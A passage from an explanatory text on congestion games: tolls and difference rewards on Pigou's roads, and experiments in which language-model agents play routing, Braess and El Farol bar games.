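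The drivers benefit from the toll only if they get the money back. Each driver's travel time plus any toll still comes to about 1 minute. The toll raises revenue worth about 250 minutes, and refunding it equally lowers each driver's total to about 0.75 minutes. The toll also makes the narrow road's combined time and toll rise twice as steeply with traffic, so drivers who all update at once need smaller steps to avoid overshooting.

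A fixed toll of half a minute works almost equally well, but whoever sets it must know the best split in advance. The price-setter may also have other aims. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) models a bar that changes its prices while its customers learn, both to raise revenue and to use its space well. On Pigou's roads, the same toll happens to achieve both aims. A fixed toll of t minutes leaves 1,000(1 − t) drivers on the narrow road, so revenue is highest at t = 0.5.

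A designer who controls the agents' rewards does not need to collect money. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed rewarding each agent by its marginal effect, which is the group's result with the agent minus the result without it. They called this the "Wonderful Life Utility", and many researchers now call it a difference reward. On Pigou's roads, removing a driver from the wide road saves 1 minute in total, and removing one of the x drivers on the narrow road saves (2x − 1)/1,000 minutes. These savings equal the costs that drivers face with the toll.

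Giving every agent the group's total reward would create the same incentives, but agents would find it much harder to learn from. Suppose each driver takes the narrow road 90% of the time. A driver who moves to the wide road reduces total delay by about 0.8 minutes. The other drivers' random choices make total delay vary with a standard deviation of about 7.6 minutes, which hides her effect in any single round. Her marginal cost on the narrow road varies by only about 0.02 minutes, so a few trips are enough to learn which road is better.

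Agents given marginal rewards can still settle in the worse equilibrium. If all three friends are in the worse café, each adds 5 to the group's total, because it would fall from 9 to 4 without her. She would add only 2 by going to the better café alone, so all three stay. In games with changing states, the marginal reward must also include the effect of an agent's action on everyone's later rewards, which is much harder to calculate.

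Kleanthis Malialis, Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proposed resource abstraction as another approach in 2016. The designer divides the resources into groups and bases each agent's reward on the state of the whole group containing the resource it chose. This gives agents a simpler signal about which part of the system is crowded. In experiments with up to 1,000 agents, including a traffic problem, agents using resource abstraction learned faster than those using difference rewards and came close to the best collective result. However, the result depends on a sensible grouping, and a designer who already knows which resources should be crowded has solved part of the problem.

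### Language-model agents on roads and in bars

Researchers have also put language models into congestion games. These agents adapt by reading about past rounds instead of updating a policy. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025), 40 simulated commuters chose between routes for 20 days. On the first day, all 40 took the route that is fastest when empty. Some then switched, and the traffic settled into a split that made travel times equal.

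The way an experimenter describes past rounds to agents can affect their behavior as much as the game itself. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 copies of GPT-4o play a Braess game for 40 rounds. Without the extra road, the equilibrium is an even split between two routes, at a cost of 300 per agent. Adding the road shifts the equilibrium to all 18 agents taking the new route, at a cost of 360 each.

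Goodyear and colleagues showed the agents their history in eight different ways. The average number of agents on the new route ranged from 4.7 to 17.7, compared with 14.8 for people in an earlier experiment. It was lowest when agents saw a full transcript with their payoffs and everybody's choices, and highest when they saw a short summary of their own choices and how much better they could have done. The short summary therefore brought the agents closest to equilibrium, but led almost all of them to the outcome that is bad for the group.

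In the game without the extra road, most agents with full transcripts switched routes together, so only about 15% were on the quieter route in a typical round. The average cost at that split is about 344, compared with 300 at equilibrium. Averaging over rounds hides this, because each route had about nine agents on average, as it would at equilibrium.

Other experiments use the El Farol bar problem, in which a night out is worthwhile only if the bar isn't too full. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), agents earn 10 at a bar that is less than 70% full, −2 at a fuller one, and 1 at home. With 100 agents, the best outcome is for 69 to go, which earns the group 721 and is also an equilibrium. But if all agents go with the same probability, the only equilibrium overcrowds the bar about 73% of the time. Each agent then earns 1 on average,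 the same as staying home every night. Agents that reason alike may struggle to split into those who go and those who stay.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran 43 such games with three or four agents and room for one or two. Larger models exceeded capacity in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, though other settings differed between the two groups. Baseline agents that go with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents exceed capacity in only 26% to 31% of rounds.

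That baseline is a poor guide to how well the models played, because the payoffs reward going more often than the baseline does. An agent scores 1 for going when attendance is within capacity and 1 for staying at home when it exceeds capacity, and loses 1 otherwise. With three agents and one place, an agent whose rivals follow the baseline wins 44% of the time by going and 11% by staying. In the equilibrium where all agents go with the same probability, attendance exceeds capacity 50% of the time in this game and 57% with four agents and two places. The smaller models therefore exceeded capacity about as often as equilibrium play would, and only the larger models did clearly worse.

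*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that language models can also leave capacity unused. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that received a tip settled near equilibrium, while those that also received a warning stopped adjusting at a point away from it.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents built on very small language models, with 20 random seeds and 500 rounds per setting. Using different models and letting the agents adapt increased overload when there was room for fewer than about half of the agents, and reduced it when there was more room. Each model only predicted the next number in a list of past attendances. Separate code turned the prediction into a decision and did most of the adapting,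 by adjusting how closely the agent followed the prediction.

Johnson also reports that some agents "profit handsomely" when capacity is scarcest. When the system had room for only one agent, it was overloaded 91.5% of the time, yet one group of agents won 84.2% of their rounds. The scoring rule counts staying out of an overloaded system as a win, so these agents must have won mostly by staying out and rarely used the resource.
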